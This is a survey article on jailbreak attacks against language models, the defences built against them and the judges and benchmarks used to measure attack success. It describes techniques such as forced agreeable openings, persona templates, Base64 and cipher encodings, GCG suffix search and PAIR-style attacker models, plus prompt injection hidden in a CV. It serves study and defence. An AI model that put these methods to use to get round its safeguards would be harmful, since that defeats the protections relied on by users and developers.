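# How jailbreak attacks, defences and evaluation methods for language models build on one another

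## What are jailbreak attacks, defences and evaluations, and why does each depend on the others?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to follow instructions but refuse some of them. If an assistant refuses to write a phishing email, then writes it when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel, the user has jailbroken it.

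Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after its release in 2022, and researchers began to study them. Some devise attacks, some build defences, and some design evaluations, which measure how often attacks succeed. Models now differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, assembled from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) lists 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI describes its attack set as basic, so a model with no universal jailbreaks in this test could still be vulnerable to a more inventive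 attacker.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection somebody else hides instructions in content the model reads to turn it against the user's intent. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains text that the candidate has hidden there to tell the model to approve it. The recruiter is both the user and the victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that the trick can work because a model receives one stream of text with no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

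People use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by who carries them out. A jailbreak comes from the system's primary user and aims to get round restrictions on its output, while indirect prompt injection comes from a third party. This distinction matters in practice because a company can ban a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but banning a recruiter would not stop an attack hidden in an applicant's CV.

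### Two causes of the vulnerability

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a model that has learned to refuse a request may comply when the request is reworded. NIST has since used them to sort hand-written attacks.

Wei and colleagues called the first one competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, so an attacker looks for a prompt that makes them conflict. In one such attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless, so training to follow instructions favours obeying it. In ordinary text, a refusal seldom follows an agreeable opening, so training to predict text favours continuing with the answer. The attack worked on GPT-4 for 7 of 32 harmful requests, compared with 2 when the researchers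 replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting. A second attack, which told the model not to use the usual wording of refusals, worked for 8 requests, and for none when they reversed its rules. The counts are small, but the comparisons are well chosen because the altered prompts were about as long and odd as the originals, so length and oddity alone cannot explain the difference.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation, where refusal training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its refusal training probably included little or none of it. It answered 11 of the 32 requests when both request and reply were in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded text and answered only one, so GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack. Attacks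 that combined several of these tricks did far better than any single trick. The strongest succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests and on 93% of another 317 that the researchers had not looked at while designing it.

Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling models up would not remove either cause, because competing objectives are part of how developers train the models and each new ability adds inputs that refusal training has to cover. They had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) pursues the second cause by combining attacks. Its hypothesis is that techniques a model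 resists individually can succeed together because its safety training did not cover the combination.

### Terms and notation

For example, a bank might put a chat assistant on its website, and fraudsters might want it to write convincing scam messages. The assistant is the target model. A fraudster who can only type messages and read the replies has black-box access. The fraudster would have white-box access if the bank had built its assistant on a model whose weights anyone can download. They could then run a copy and use its internals to calculate which extra characters in a prompt would make a compliant answer more likely. White-box access matters for closed models too, because prompts found on an open model sometimes work on a closed one.

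The bank may add a guard model, a separate model that reads each message first and blocks the ones that look like attempts at fraud. The guard can also block harmless messages, such as a customer's question about how to recognise a phishing email, which is called over-refusal. Utility is how well the defended assistant still answers ordinary requests, such as a question about overdraft fees.

Testing an attack requires a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. A crude judge might count every response that lacks a stock refusal phrase as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which the judge finds a success, so 30 successes on 100 requests make an ASR of 30%, though studies differ in the exact definition.

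Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set this out in notation that takes only a few symbols. Write P for a harmful request, t for the transformation that disguises it, and L for the model. The model receives t(P) and produces the response L(t(P)). The judge J returns 1 if that response gives the attacker what P asked for, and 0 otherwise. For a set of n requests:

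ASR = (1/n) × the sum of J(L(t(P))) over all n requests.

The judge has to compare the response with P, the original request, because the disguised version may look innocent. It also has to put every response into one of two categories, and many responses fit neither. Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand and used a third category for garbled or irrelevant answers. When they sent requests to Claude v1.3 in a simple letter-substitution cipher, 3% of the responses were successes, 6% were refusals and 91% fell into the third category. A judge that counted every response except refusals as a success would have reported a 94% success rate.

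### Six choices behind one number

A published attack success rate therefore depends on at least six choices: the attack, the defence, the model, the set of requests, the judge, and the query budget (the number of tries the attacker gets). Changing any one of them can greatly alter the result.

The budget, meaning the number of tries allowed per request, is the easiest to overlook. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, and counted a request as a success if any try worked. The success rate was 58% with 5 tries per request and 98% with 80. An attack paper that gave its own method 80 tries and the undisguised requests 5 would show a large improvement even if the method had no effect. Luo and Han mainly studied the choice of defence. They tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found none that was best everywhere.

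A benchmark's requests may be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier benchmark, on which models had shown success rates of 31% to 52% with no attack applied. Some asked for things that no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids, such as tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers also describe two judges, one a fixed rule and the other built on GPT-4, that often marked a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful, which made that model look less safe than it was.

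The effect of changing the type of attack also varies by model. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapts after each reply. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits with single prompts to nearly 25% in conversation. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the rate fell from a relatively high level with single prompts to about 8% in conversation, the lowest of the models tested. A model's settings also affect the result. With Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode off, 88% of the conversational attacks succeeded, compared with roughly half as many with it on.

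### How attack, defence and judge shape one another

The six choices depend on one another because the people who make one usually work from the products of the others. Even a careful reader therefore can't allow for each choice separately. The bank example, continued here with invented figures, shows how this dependence arises.

The bank's security team starts with the attacks it can find, role-play prompts from public forums. It trains a guard model on them, and the attack success rate (ASR) for role play falls from 60% to 5%, but the guard is fitted to the attacks the team happened to find. Something similar seems to have happened with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues found evidence that its developer, Anthropic, had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. The model even refused a harmless request inside one of those prompts. Yet a combination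 of other tricks succeeded on 84% of the same 32 requests, and at least one attack in the collection worked for each request. Newer models show a similar pattern. In Luo and Han's tests, three well-known persona prompts did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while a template that disguises the request as a different kind of task reached an ASR of 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.

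Next, a research group sets out to beat the bank's guard. Its program rewrites each of 100 harmful requests over and over, and keeps a rewriting whenever the judge returns 1. The judge is the crude rule that looks for stock refusals. The group reports an ASR of 70%. People who read the responses find 20 real answers; the other 50 are rambling text that neither refuses nor helps. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

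(share of real successes that the judge catches) × a + (share of failures that it wrongly counts) × (1 − a).

Here that is 1 × 0.20 + 0.625 × 0.80 = 0.70. The search was built to raise the judge's score, and it did so more easily by confusing the model than by getting answers out of it. Real attacks work this way too. NIST describes automated methods that train an attacking model using rewards from a classifier of harmful output. Chouldechova and colleagues formally define an attack method as a process that takes in a judge, a model and a set of requests, and returns transformations.

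The bank then retrains its guard on the 70 prompts that the judge marked as successes. Most of them contain strange spelling, so the guard learns to block strange spelling. In the retest it stops all 50 nonsense prompts but only 2 of the 20 real ones. The ASR drops from 70% to 18%, and the bank announces that it has cut successful attacks by three quarters, but real successes have fallen by only a tenth. The guard also now blocks customers who make typing mistakes when they ask about their overdraft.

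Somebody notices that the rule is a poor judge and replaces it with a model. The evaluators validate the new judge against human labels on the responses they have, which all came from role play and the search program, and its labels match the human ones 96% of the time. Later, somebody discovers that the assistant will answer fraud requests in a cipher. The new judge has never been given a response in cipher, fails to recognise the harm, and returns 0. The search program therefore discards its cipher prompts as failures, the guard's training data includes none of them, and the reported ASR stays low. Wei and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem, in which a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful exchange written in it.

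The fault could as easily have begun with the attacks or the defence. If the forum prompts had all been in English, the guard and the judge would both have passed tests that were only in English. A defence can also set the direction of attack research. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how early white-box attacks added strings of gibberish to a request, which filters for improbable text can easily reject, and how later attacks got past the filters by also optimising for readability. NIST observes more generally that new defences often look very powerful until an unforeseen type of attack arrives.

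Having people read the responses avoids this circular dependence, but it takes a lot of work. Wei and colleagues labelled about 5,500 responses by hand, covering three models and 30 attacks, because so many outputs were encoded or garbled. Automated searches produce far more text than that, so most evaluators rely on a rule or a model, and its systematic errors carry over into their results.

Many published methods share a framework, meaning a general procedure such as a genetic algorithm, which makes new prompts from the best of the last batch. They differ in one component, such as how they score each candidate. The 2024 AutoJailbreak paper argued that progress stalls when researchers tune methods only inside one framework. A testable version of this claim is that such work improves individual components, such as a search that earns a higher score from the same judge, but attackers find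 few real weaknesses they did not already know how to look for, and defenders get little protection against methods they have not yet seen.

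## How do the main families of attack descend from one another?

To test this claim, we need to find out which component each new attack changed, and why. Most published attacks belong to one of four lines: handwritten templates, gradient search, genetic search, and attacker models that rewrite prompts. Most of the best-known automated methods appeared within months of each other in 2023, so "descent" often means that one method does a step differently from another, not that its inventors started from the other.

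### Hand-written templates

A template is a fixed text with a gap for the harmful request. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoJailbreak*, describe the usual form as an elaborate scenario. Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tried many templates on Gemma-7B-IT, a small open model from Google. One that gives the model a persona to override its instructions succeeded on 66% of requests, and one that presents the harmful content as an encyclopedia article succeeded on 19%. The best attack put five invented dialogues before the real question and succeeded 83% of the time. The median across all 35 attack methods was 4%.

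Templates are easy to reuse, but developers can train models against a fixed text. Lu and colleagues think fine-tuning can easily counter them, after which someone has to write a new one. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports how 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreak prompts, and presents a prototype that generates such prompts automatically.

### Gradient search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the human writer with a calculation. It needs white-box access. The attacker adds a short suffix to the harmful request and chooses a target, which is the compliant opening they want from the model. The suffix and the target both consist of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GCG looks for the suffix x that minimises this loss:

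loss(x) = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)]

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th target token after reading the request, the suffix and the earlier target tokens. At each step, the program uses gradients to estimate which token swaps in the suffix would reduce the loss, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. This is slow, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the original settings as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a 20-token suffix.

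*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, lists 33 search methods it used as a starting point. At most 27 of these can be descendants of GCG, rather than the more than 30 the paper claims, because the list includes GCG itself and five forerunners, the oldest from 2019. A few of the 27 use no gradients.

Many of the descendants change one part of GCG to deal with a particular weakness:

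- **Cost.** Probe Sampling uses a smaller model to speed up the testing of swaps. MAC smooths the gradient over successive steps, so that one noisy estimate matters less.
- **The target.** A model can produce the compliant opening and then say nothing useful. REINFORCE-GCG replaces the fixed target with a reward from a judge that reads the responses. TAO adds a penalty when refusals are likely.
- **Readability.** To get past filters that reject gibberish, COLD-Attack adds a term to the loss that favours fluent text.
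- **Position.** SlotGCG inserts tokens at chosen points inside the request, where GCG puts them all at the end.
- **Access.** PRS makes random changes and keeps those that raise the probability of the target's first token, so the attacker needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

These many changes brought only limited general progress. *Claudini* removed everything specific to jailbreaking and gave each method the same computing budget to make five models output arbitrary strings. Only six of the 27 later methods reached a lower average loss than GCG. This tests only search ability, so it is unfair to methods that mainly contributed a better target or more readable text.

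### Genetic search

Genetic search keeps a pool of whole prompts in ordinary language and alters the most promising, called parents, to make the next batch. Lu and colleagues trace the development of this approach through four methods.

AutoDAN starts from hand-written templates, so its prompts stay readable, and it scores each prompt with a loss much like GCG's. An attacker needs the model's probabilities to calculate that loss, although Lu and colleagues class AutoDAN as a black-box attack. OpenSesame doesn't need those probabilities because it scores the text of the response by how close its meaning is to the desired answer.

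GPTFuzzer improves the starting prompts by inserting the request into existing jailbreak templates. It improves the alterations by having a language model rewrite those templates in five ways, whereas OpenSesame makes random changes. Lu and colleagues judged that the five kinds of rewriting kept prompts varied and coherent. SMJ (2024) starts from a wider range of prompts, so its search is less likely to settle early on a mediocre one, and alters them by changing their syntax.

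### Attacker models

The alterations in genetic search are mostly blind because the procedure doesn't work out why the last prompt failed. PAIR (2023) uses a second language model to do this. The attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's response, reasons about what to change and tries again. The title of the PAIR paper refers to jailbreaks in twenty queries, a tiny fraction of the number GCG needs.

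TAP (2023) explores several prompt revisions at once, as branches of a tree. An evaluator discards early any that have drifted from the original request, to avoid wasting queries on them. SBJ changes the attacker, using the target model itself, and Tastle changes the starting prompt, using a long jailbreak prompt that is already close to working. Lu and colleagues found that long starting prompts often confused the attacker model, so they went back to starting from the plain request.

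PAIR's attacker learns only within the current conversation. Nasr and colleagues built one that also learns between conversations, through reinforcement learning. It gets 32 sessions for each example, with five tries at the target per session and a score after each try. Training then adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. AgenticRed (2026) goes further and searches over designs for the attacking system itself.

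### Encoding and multi-turn attacks

Encoding attacks change the form of a request and need no search. After the Base64 attack that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023, researchers tried languages with little training data, letters drawn in artistic fonts, and requests hidden in program code. Skilled attackers still rely on this approach. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen disguise the input and output with ciphers, and some of the 28 combine several strategies. All 28 are templates that can be constructed without a language model, which suggests that Lu and colleagues dismissed fixed templates too soon.

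Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over a conversation. GOAT (2024) and X-Teaming (2025) automate this by extending earlier attacks in which one language model writes prompts to jailbreak another. X-Teaming uses several cooperating agents.

### One loop, different components

Nasr and colleagues argue that most successful prompting attacks, including those by people, follow the same four steps, abbreviated PSSU: propose candidate prompts, score how well each one works, select the best and update whatever will produce the next batch. In their human competition, contestants typed an attack, watched what the target did, picked out what had worked and revised it.

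The table fills in the loop for seven methods.

| Method | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Use gradients to suggest token swaps | Loss on the target opening | Keep the swap with the lowest loss | Change the suffix |
| AutoDAN | Alter prompts that began as hand-written templates | Loss on the target answer | Make the best prompts parents | Replace the pool with their offspring |
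| OpenSesame | Alter prompts at random | Similarity of the response to the desired answer | Make the best prompts parents | Replace the pool with their offspring |
| GPTFuzzer | Have a model rewrite a template in one of five ways | A classifier's verdict on the response | Keep templates that succeed | Add them to the pool |
| PAIR | Have an attacker model revise its last prompt | A judge model's rating of the response | Stop at a success, otherwise carry on from the latest attempt | Show the attacker the response and rating |
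| TAP | Have an attacker model write several revisions | A check for relevance, then a rating of the response | Drop off-topic and low-rated prompts | Branch from the survivors |
| Search attack of Nasr and colleagues | Have a model write new versions of past attempts | A critic model's comments and rating from 1 to 10 | Keep the best prompt in each band of length and diversity | Store it and show the model a new sample of attempts |

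GPTFuzzer and PAIR belong to different lines, but both use one language model to rewrite a prompt and another to assess the response. GPTFuzzer keeps a pool of prompts, whereas PAIR keeps a conversation. The search attack in the last row, which Nasr and colleagues ran against prompt-injection defences, has features of both. It is a genetic algorithm in which a language model makes the alterations and can read earlier attempts and what went wrong with them. Nasr and colleagues tried two versions of the genetic algorithm and doubted that the choice had much effect. They had more trouble with the score. A score that records only success or failure does not show which failures came close, so the search becomes little better than guessing. The target's probabilities did not help either, so they used a critic model to score the attempts.

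Whether two kinds of attack count as separate frameworks depends on the level of description. Lu and colleagues treat genetic search and attacker models as two frameworks. Nasr and colleagues put both in one category, "search-based" methods, and have separate categories for gradient, reinforcement-learning and human attacks. *Claudini* groups OpenSesame with GCG's relatives because both can search for a string of tokens, and treats PAIR and TAP separately.

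The argument that tuning inside one framework holds back progress depends on what counts as a framework. Lu and colleagues would see giving a genetic algorithm PAIR's attacker model as combining frameworks, while Nasr and colleagues would see it as changing one component of a search. If PSSU counts as a single framework, it includes almost any attack that proceeds by trial and error, and nearly all work on attacks would then count as holding back progress. Testing the argument requires deciding in advance how broadly to define a framework.

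### Is there a shared cause inside the model?

The attacks might also be related in that they all exploit the same weakness. If so, a defence that repairs it should work against future attacks too. Researchers have looked for such a weakness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones:

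r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Removing the part of the activations along r largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful requests, and adding r made models refuse harmless instructions. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that this held for 13 open-weight chat models. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes of the kind GCG produces suppress this refusal direction, according to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026).

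Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested whether other attacks do the same. They applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates to 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For each attack, they measured how the successful prompts shifted the average activation, then calculated the cosine similarity between that shift and the direction opposite to r (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). All four attacks scored well above a random baseline on all three models. When they reset the activation along r to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. They concluded that the attacks share a universal mechanism.

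However, the similarity is only partial. In the charts, it stays below about 0.5 for Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 for Gemma. At 0.5, the refusal direction accounts for a quarter of the squared length of the shift, so attacks could still differ considerably in the rest. The reset experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. Adding r can make a model refuse even harmless instructions, so restoring it might block an attack that had worked in some other way.

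Kirch, Field and Casper came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Their evidence came from 10,800 jailbreak attempts on Gemma-7B-IT. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods seen in training, a linear probe, which can only use a single direction in the activations, was right 93% of the time and a non-linear one 87%. They then tested the probes on a method left out of the training data, repeating this for each of the nine most successful methods. Average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probe and 59% for the non-linear one, where guessing would give 50%.

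Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), in an expanded version of the paper, found much the same on five models. Their probes' accuracy on unseen attacks was typically below 70%, though consistently higher on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. They acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes cannot detect. A simpler explanation for the drop is that a probe could do well on known attacks just by recognising the method, since in the Gemma data two methods succeeded on 83% and 66% of requests while most succeeded on fewer than 10%. Recognising known methods would not help with a new one, whether or not the attacks shared a cause.

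The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Both studies used Gemma-7B and HarmBench's classifier as the judge, and both included GCG and AutoDAN, so these choices can't explain the disagreement. But Yu and colleagues measured what successful prompts have in common on average, whereas Kirch and colleagues tried to separate successes from failures. Both sets of measurements could be right if failed attacks also weaken the refusal signal, but not enough to succeed.

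More recent work suggests that r mixes two things together. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for recognising that a request is harmful and another for refusing it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used this distinction to compare three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and report similar patterns on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Attack | Signal that the request is harmful | Signal to refuse |
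|---|---|---|
| DAN, a persona template | Stays active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Stays active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR is hard to reconcile with a universal mechanism because Yu and colleagues had found that it suppresses the refusal feature. The findings may differ partly because the two groups use different labels. Yu and colleagues computed their feature by comparing harmful with harmless requests, and they describe it as a predictor of harmfulness. What they measured as a drop in refusal could therefore have been a drop in what Chua and colleagues call the harmfulness signal. Chua and colleagues also found that with DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again after the model had started to answer, too late to stop it. They tested only three attacks and left out gradient search because Arditi and colleagues had already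 covered it.

Two other studies also provide evidence against a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies different directions for 11 categories of refusal, though pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The best single direction separated refusals from compliance with a score of only 0.727, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the refusal direction back did not restore refusals at any strength, unlike in Yu and colleagues' experiment. These attacks require control over the reply as well as the prompt, so they may bypass a decision that ordinary jailbreaks have to influence.

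Some evidence still suggests that the attack families share a common element. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to refuse through several directions at once. Jailbreak prompts weakened the first five of these directions by 10% to 58%, but did not suppress them all at the same time. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found that activations on jailbreak prompts differ from those on benign prompts across several models. This is weaker evidence because the study did not compare attack families with each other, and some of its models had no safety training.

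The evidence so far suggests that many attacks weaken the process leading to refusal, but at different points. Refining persona prompts may therefore teach researchers a lot about how to suppress refusal when a model detects that a request is harmful, but much less about how PAIR prevents that detection. Nearly all the measurements come from open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the attacks differ in the same way on the much larger closed models that most people use.

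## How is jailbreak success measured, and how does the measure steer research?

The researchers who disagreed about whether jailbreaks share a cause inside the model all used HarmBench's classifier to decide which prompts had worked, so an error in that judge would have affected both sets of results. Since 2023, researchers have replaced their judges and sets of test requests several times, usually to fix a fault in an earlier version.

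### From refusal phrases to model judges

Keyword matching, which Zou and colleagues used for GCG in 2023, checks a response for stock refusal phrases. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. However, it counts rambling answers as successes, as in the bank example, and Lu and colleagues point out that it can also count a successful attack as a failure when the model begins with a refusal but then gives the harmful information anyway.

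Trained classifiers do not depend on particular phrases. Researchers train a small language model on responses labelled harmful or harmless until it can tell them apart. How well this works depends on the examples. Huang and colleagues trained such a classifier in 2023 and noticed that it flagged responses containing only the special markers for an unknown word or the end of a text. Chouldechova and colleagues report that Huang's team had to filter these responses out.

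A model judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for scoring. It can check whether a response answers the request. It also has biases, including a documented bias toward its own text, and switching to a model judge can reverse the ranking of models by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. Under a rule-based judge, the paper's attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

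More recent benchmarks try to make model judges more accurate, or at least report their error rates. Scale AI's *Fortress*, which covers weapons, terrorism and crime, has a separate marking scheme for each request and a panel of model judges to apply it. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports that the judge in version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark has a false "safe" rate of 17.1% and a false "unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If 29.7% is the share of safe responses that the judge flags as unsafe, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on nearly 30% of requests.

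### AutoJailbreak's test of three judges

Lu and colleagues compared a keyword rule, a classifier and a model judge with human evaluation on responses to TAP, the attack that explores prompt revisions as branches of a tree. They reported each method's true positive rate (the share of real jailbreaks it catches) and false positive rate (the share of failed attempts it counts as successes).

The paper reports only percentages. All six are consistent with 23 real jailbreaks among 96 responses, and the test set has 96 requests, so the counts and the last column below are inferred from those percentages.

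| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 65.22% (15 of 23) | 8.22% (6 of 73) | 21.9% |
| Keyword rule | 34.78% (8 of 23) | 21.92% (16 of 73) | 25.0% |
| Classifier | 8.70% (2 of 23) | 5.48% (4 of 73) | 6.3% |

The true success rate on these counts is 24.0%. The keyword rule gives the closest estimate because its false alarms happen to offset the jailbreaks it misses, but two thirds of the successes it reports are false. A judge's overall success rate can therefore be accurate even when most of its reported successes are false, and an attack that learned from those reported successes would learn mostly from failed attempts.

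The model judge did best by a wide margin, so Lu and colleagues adopted it, even though it missed about a third of the real jailbreaks. The classifier probably did poorly because they had trained it on five datasets of toxic text, such as abusive comments, whereas a successful jailbreak often produces calm, polite instructions. We can therefore infer little from this test about classifiers trained on jailbreak responses.

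To account for responses that neither refuse nor help, they sorted results into jailbreaks, off-topic answers (which they call hallucination) and refusals (which they call alignment). The model judge first checks whether a response contains harmful information. If it contains none, the judge determines whether the model refused or answered off topic. When they ran PAIR against GPT-3.5, 18.8% of responses were jailbreaks, 42.7% were off topic and 38.5% were refusals.

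Counting off-topic answers as a third category also changes how effective a defence looks. One tested defence summarises each prompt before the model sees it. On GPT-3.5, it cut the success rate of hand-written templates from 56.5% to 1.0%, but refusals also fell, from 33.3% to 16.4%, while off-topic answers rose from 10.2% to 82.6%. The defence worked mostly by stopping the model from understanding what the user wanted.

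### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the two error rates are known, it should be possible to work back from the measured success rate to the true one. Rearranging the formula for the expected ASR that Chouldechova and colleagues use gives the standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Lu and colleagues measured a 30.2% success rate for TAP on GPT-4. Correcting for their model judge's error rates gives (0.302 − 0.0822) / (0.6522 − 0.0822), or about 39%. One of their own attacks, which combines parts of several attacker-model methods, had a measured success rate of 80.2% on GPT-4. The same correction gives an impossible 126%. With a judge that catches 65% of real jailbreaks, the measured rate cannot exceed 65%, even if every response is a jailbreak.

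Chance could explain that result alone. With only 23 real jailbreaks in the test, the judge's true positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 80%, and a score of 80.2% would then be just possible if nearly every attack had worked. But Lu and colleagues also report 99.0% for their genetic attack on three models, Vicuna, Qwen and Mistral, which is too high for any error rates the test makes plausible. The judge's error rates must differ between attacks or between the models under attack. Perhaps TAP's successes are often partial answers that are hard to classify, while the genetic attack's are blatant.

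So the 39% is also unreliable unless the judge makes the same errors on GPT-4's responses as it did in the test. A trustworthy correction would need human labels for each combination of attack and model, and evaluators use a model judge to avoid that labelling. Part of the 50-point gap between TAP and the combined attack may therefore come from the judge's errors.

### Which requests to test

AdvBench, released with GCG in 2023, gave researchers a common set of harmful requests, so they no longer had to write their own as Wei and colleagues had done. HarmBench (2024) addressed differences in how researchers ran their tests. It found that the measured success rate fell as the target model produced more text, and therefore called for everyone to fix the length of responses. JailbreakBench (2024) standardised more of the set-up and distinguished black-box attacks, white-box attacks and attacks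 transferred from another model.

Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that HarmBench solved the real problem by fixing the length of responses. Adding text to the end of a harmful response seldom makes it harmless, so a success rate that falls with length suggests that the judge makes more mistakes on long responses. Using the same response length for every model would hide this error without removing it.

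Standard conditions also don't help if the requests are poorly chosen. Chu and colleagues (2024) wrote the flawed set of 160 requests that includes the dating-app question, with ten requests for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. They reported that attacks in the Political Activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category and judged that an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

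Benchmarks published since then address two further faults. The first is that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test set made up only of harmful requests. Fortress pairs each of its roughly 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one, and reports separate scores for risk and over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index based on the same principle. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

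The other fault is that developers can train on a public set, deliberately or by accident, so a model may do well on the set's exact wording and badly on anything else. Scale AI keeps about half of the Fortress prompts private. Its earlier set, *Adversarial Robustness*, contained 1,000 prompts written by people and has been out of use since January 2025. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker keeps its test items private and draws on attacks from public competitions. However, outsiders cannot check private prompts for faults. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the faulty political requests because Chu and colleagues had published them.

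### Four definitions of the attack success rate

Suppose an attacker makes N tries at each of n requests. J(i,k) is 1 if the judge rules try k at request i a success, and 0 otherwise. "Max" is the largest verdict in a group, so it is 1 if any verdict in the group is a success.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | (1/nN) × sum of J(i,k) over all requests and tries | How often a single try works |
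| Best-of-N ASR | (1/n) × sum over requests of max J(i,k) over the N tries | Share of requests on which at least one of N tries works |
| ASR over variants | (1/n) × sum over requests of max J(i,v) over the variants v | Share of requests on which at least one of several disguises works |
| ASR under a query budget B | (1/n) × number of requests with q(i) ≤ B | Share of requests on which the attacker succeeds within B queries |

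In the third row, J(i,v) is the verdict when the attacker sends request i in disguise v. In the fourth row, q(i) is the number of queries the attacker has used by the first success on request i, including search queries. Researchers have to specify which queries count towards the budget, because an attacker can run GCG's long search on an open model and then send only the finished prompt to a closed model.

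Depending on which of these measures they use, researchers can honestly report very different success rates for the same attack. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

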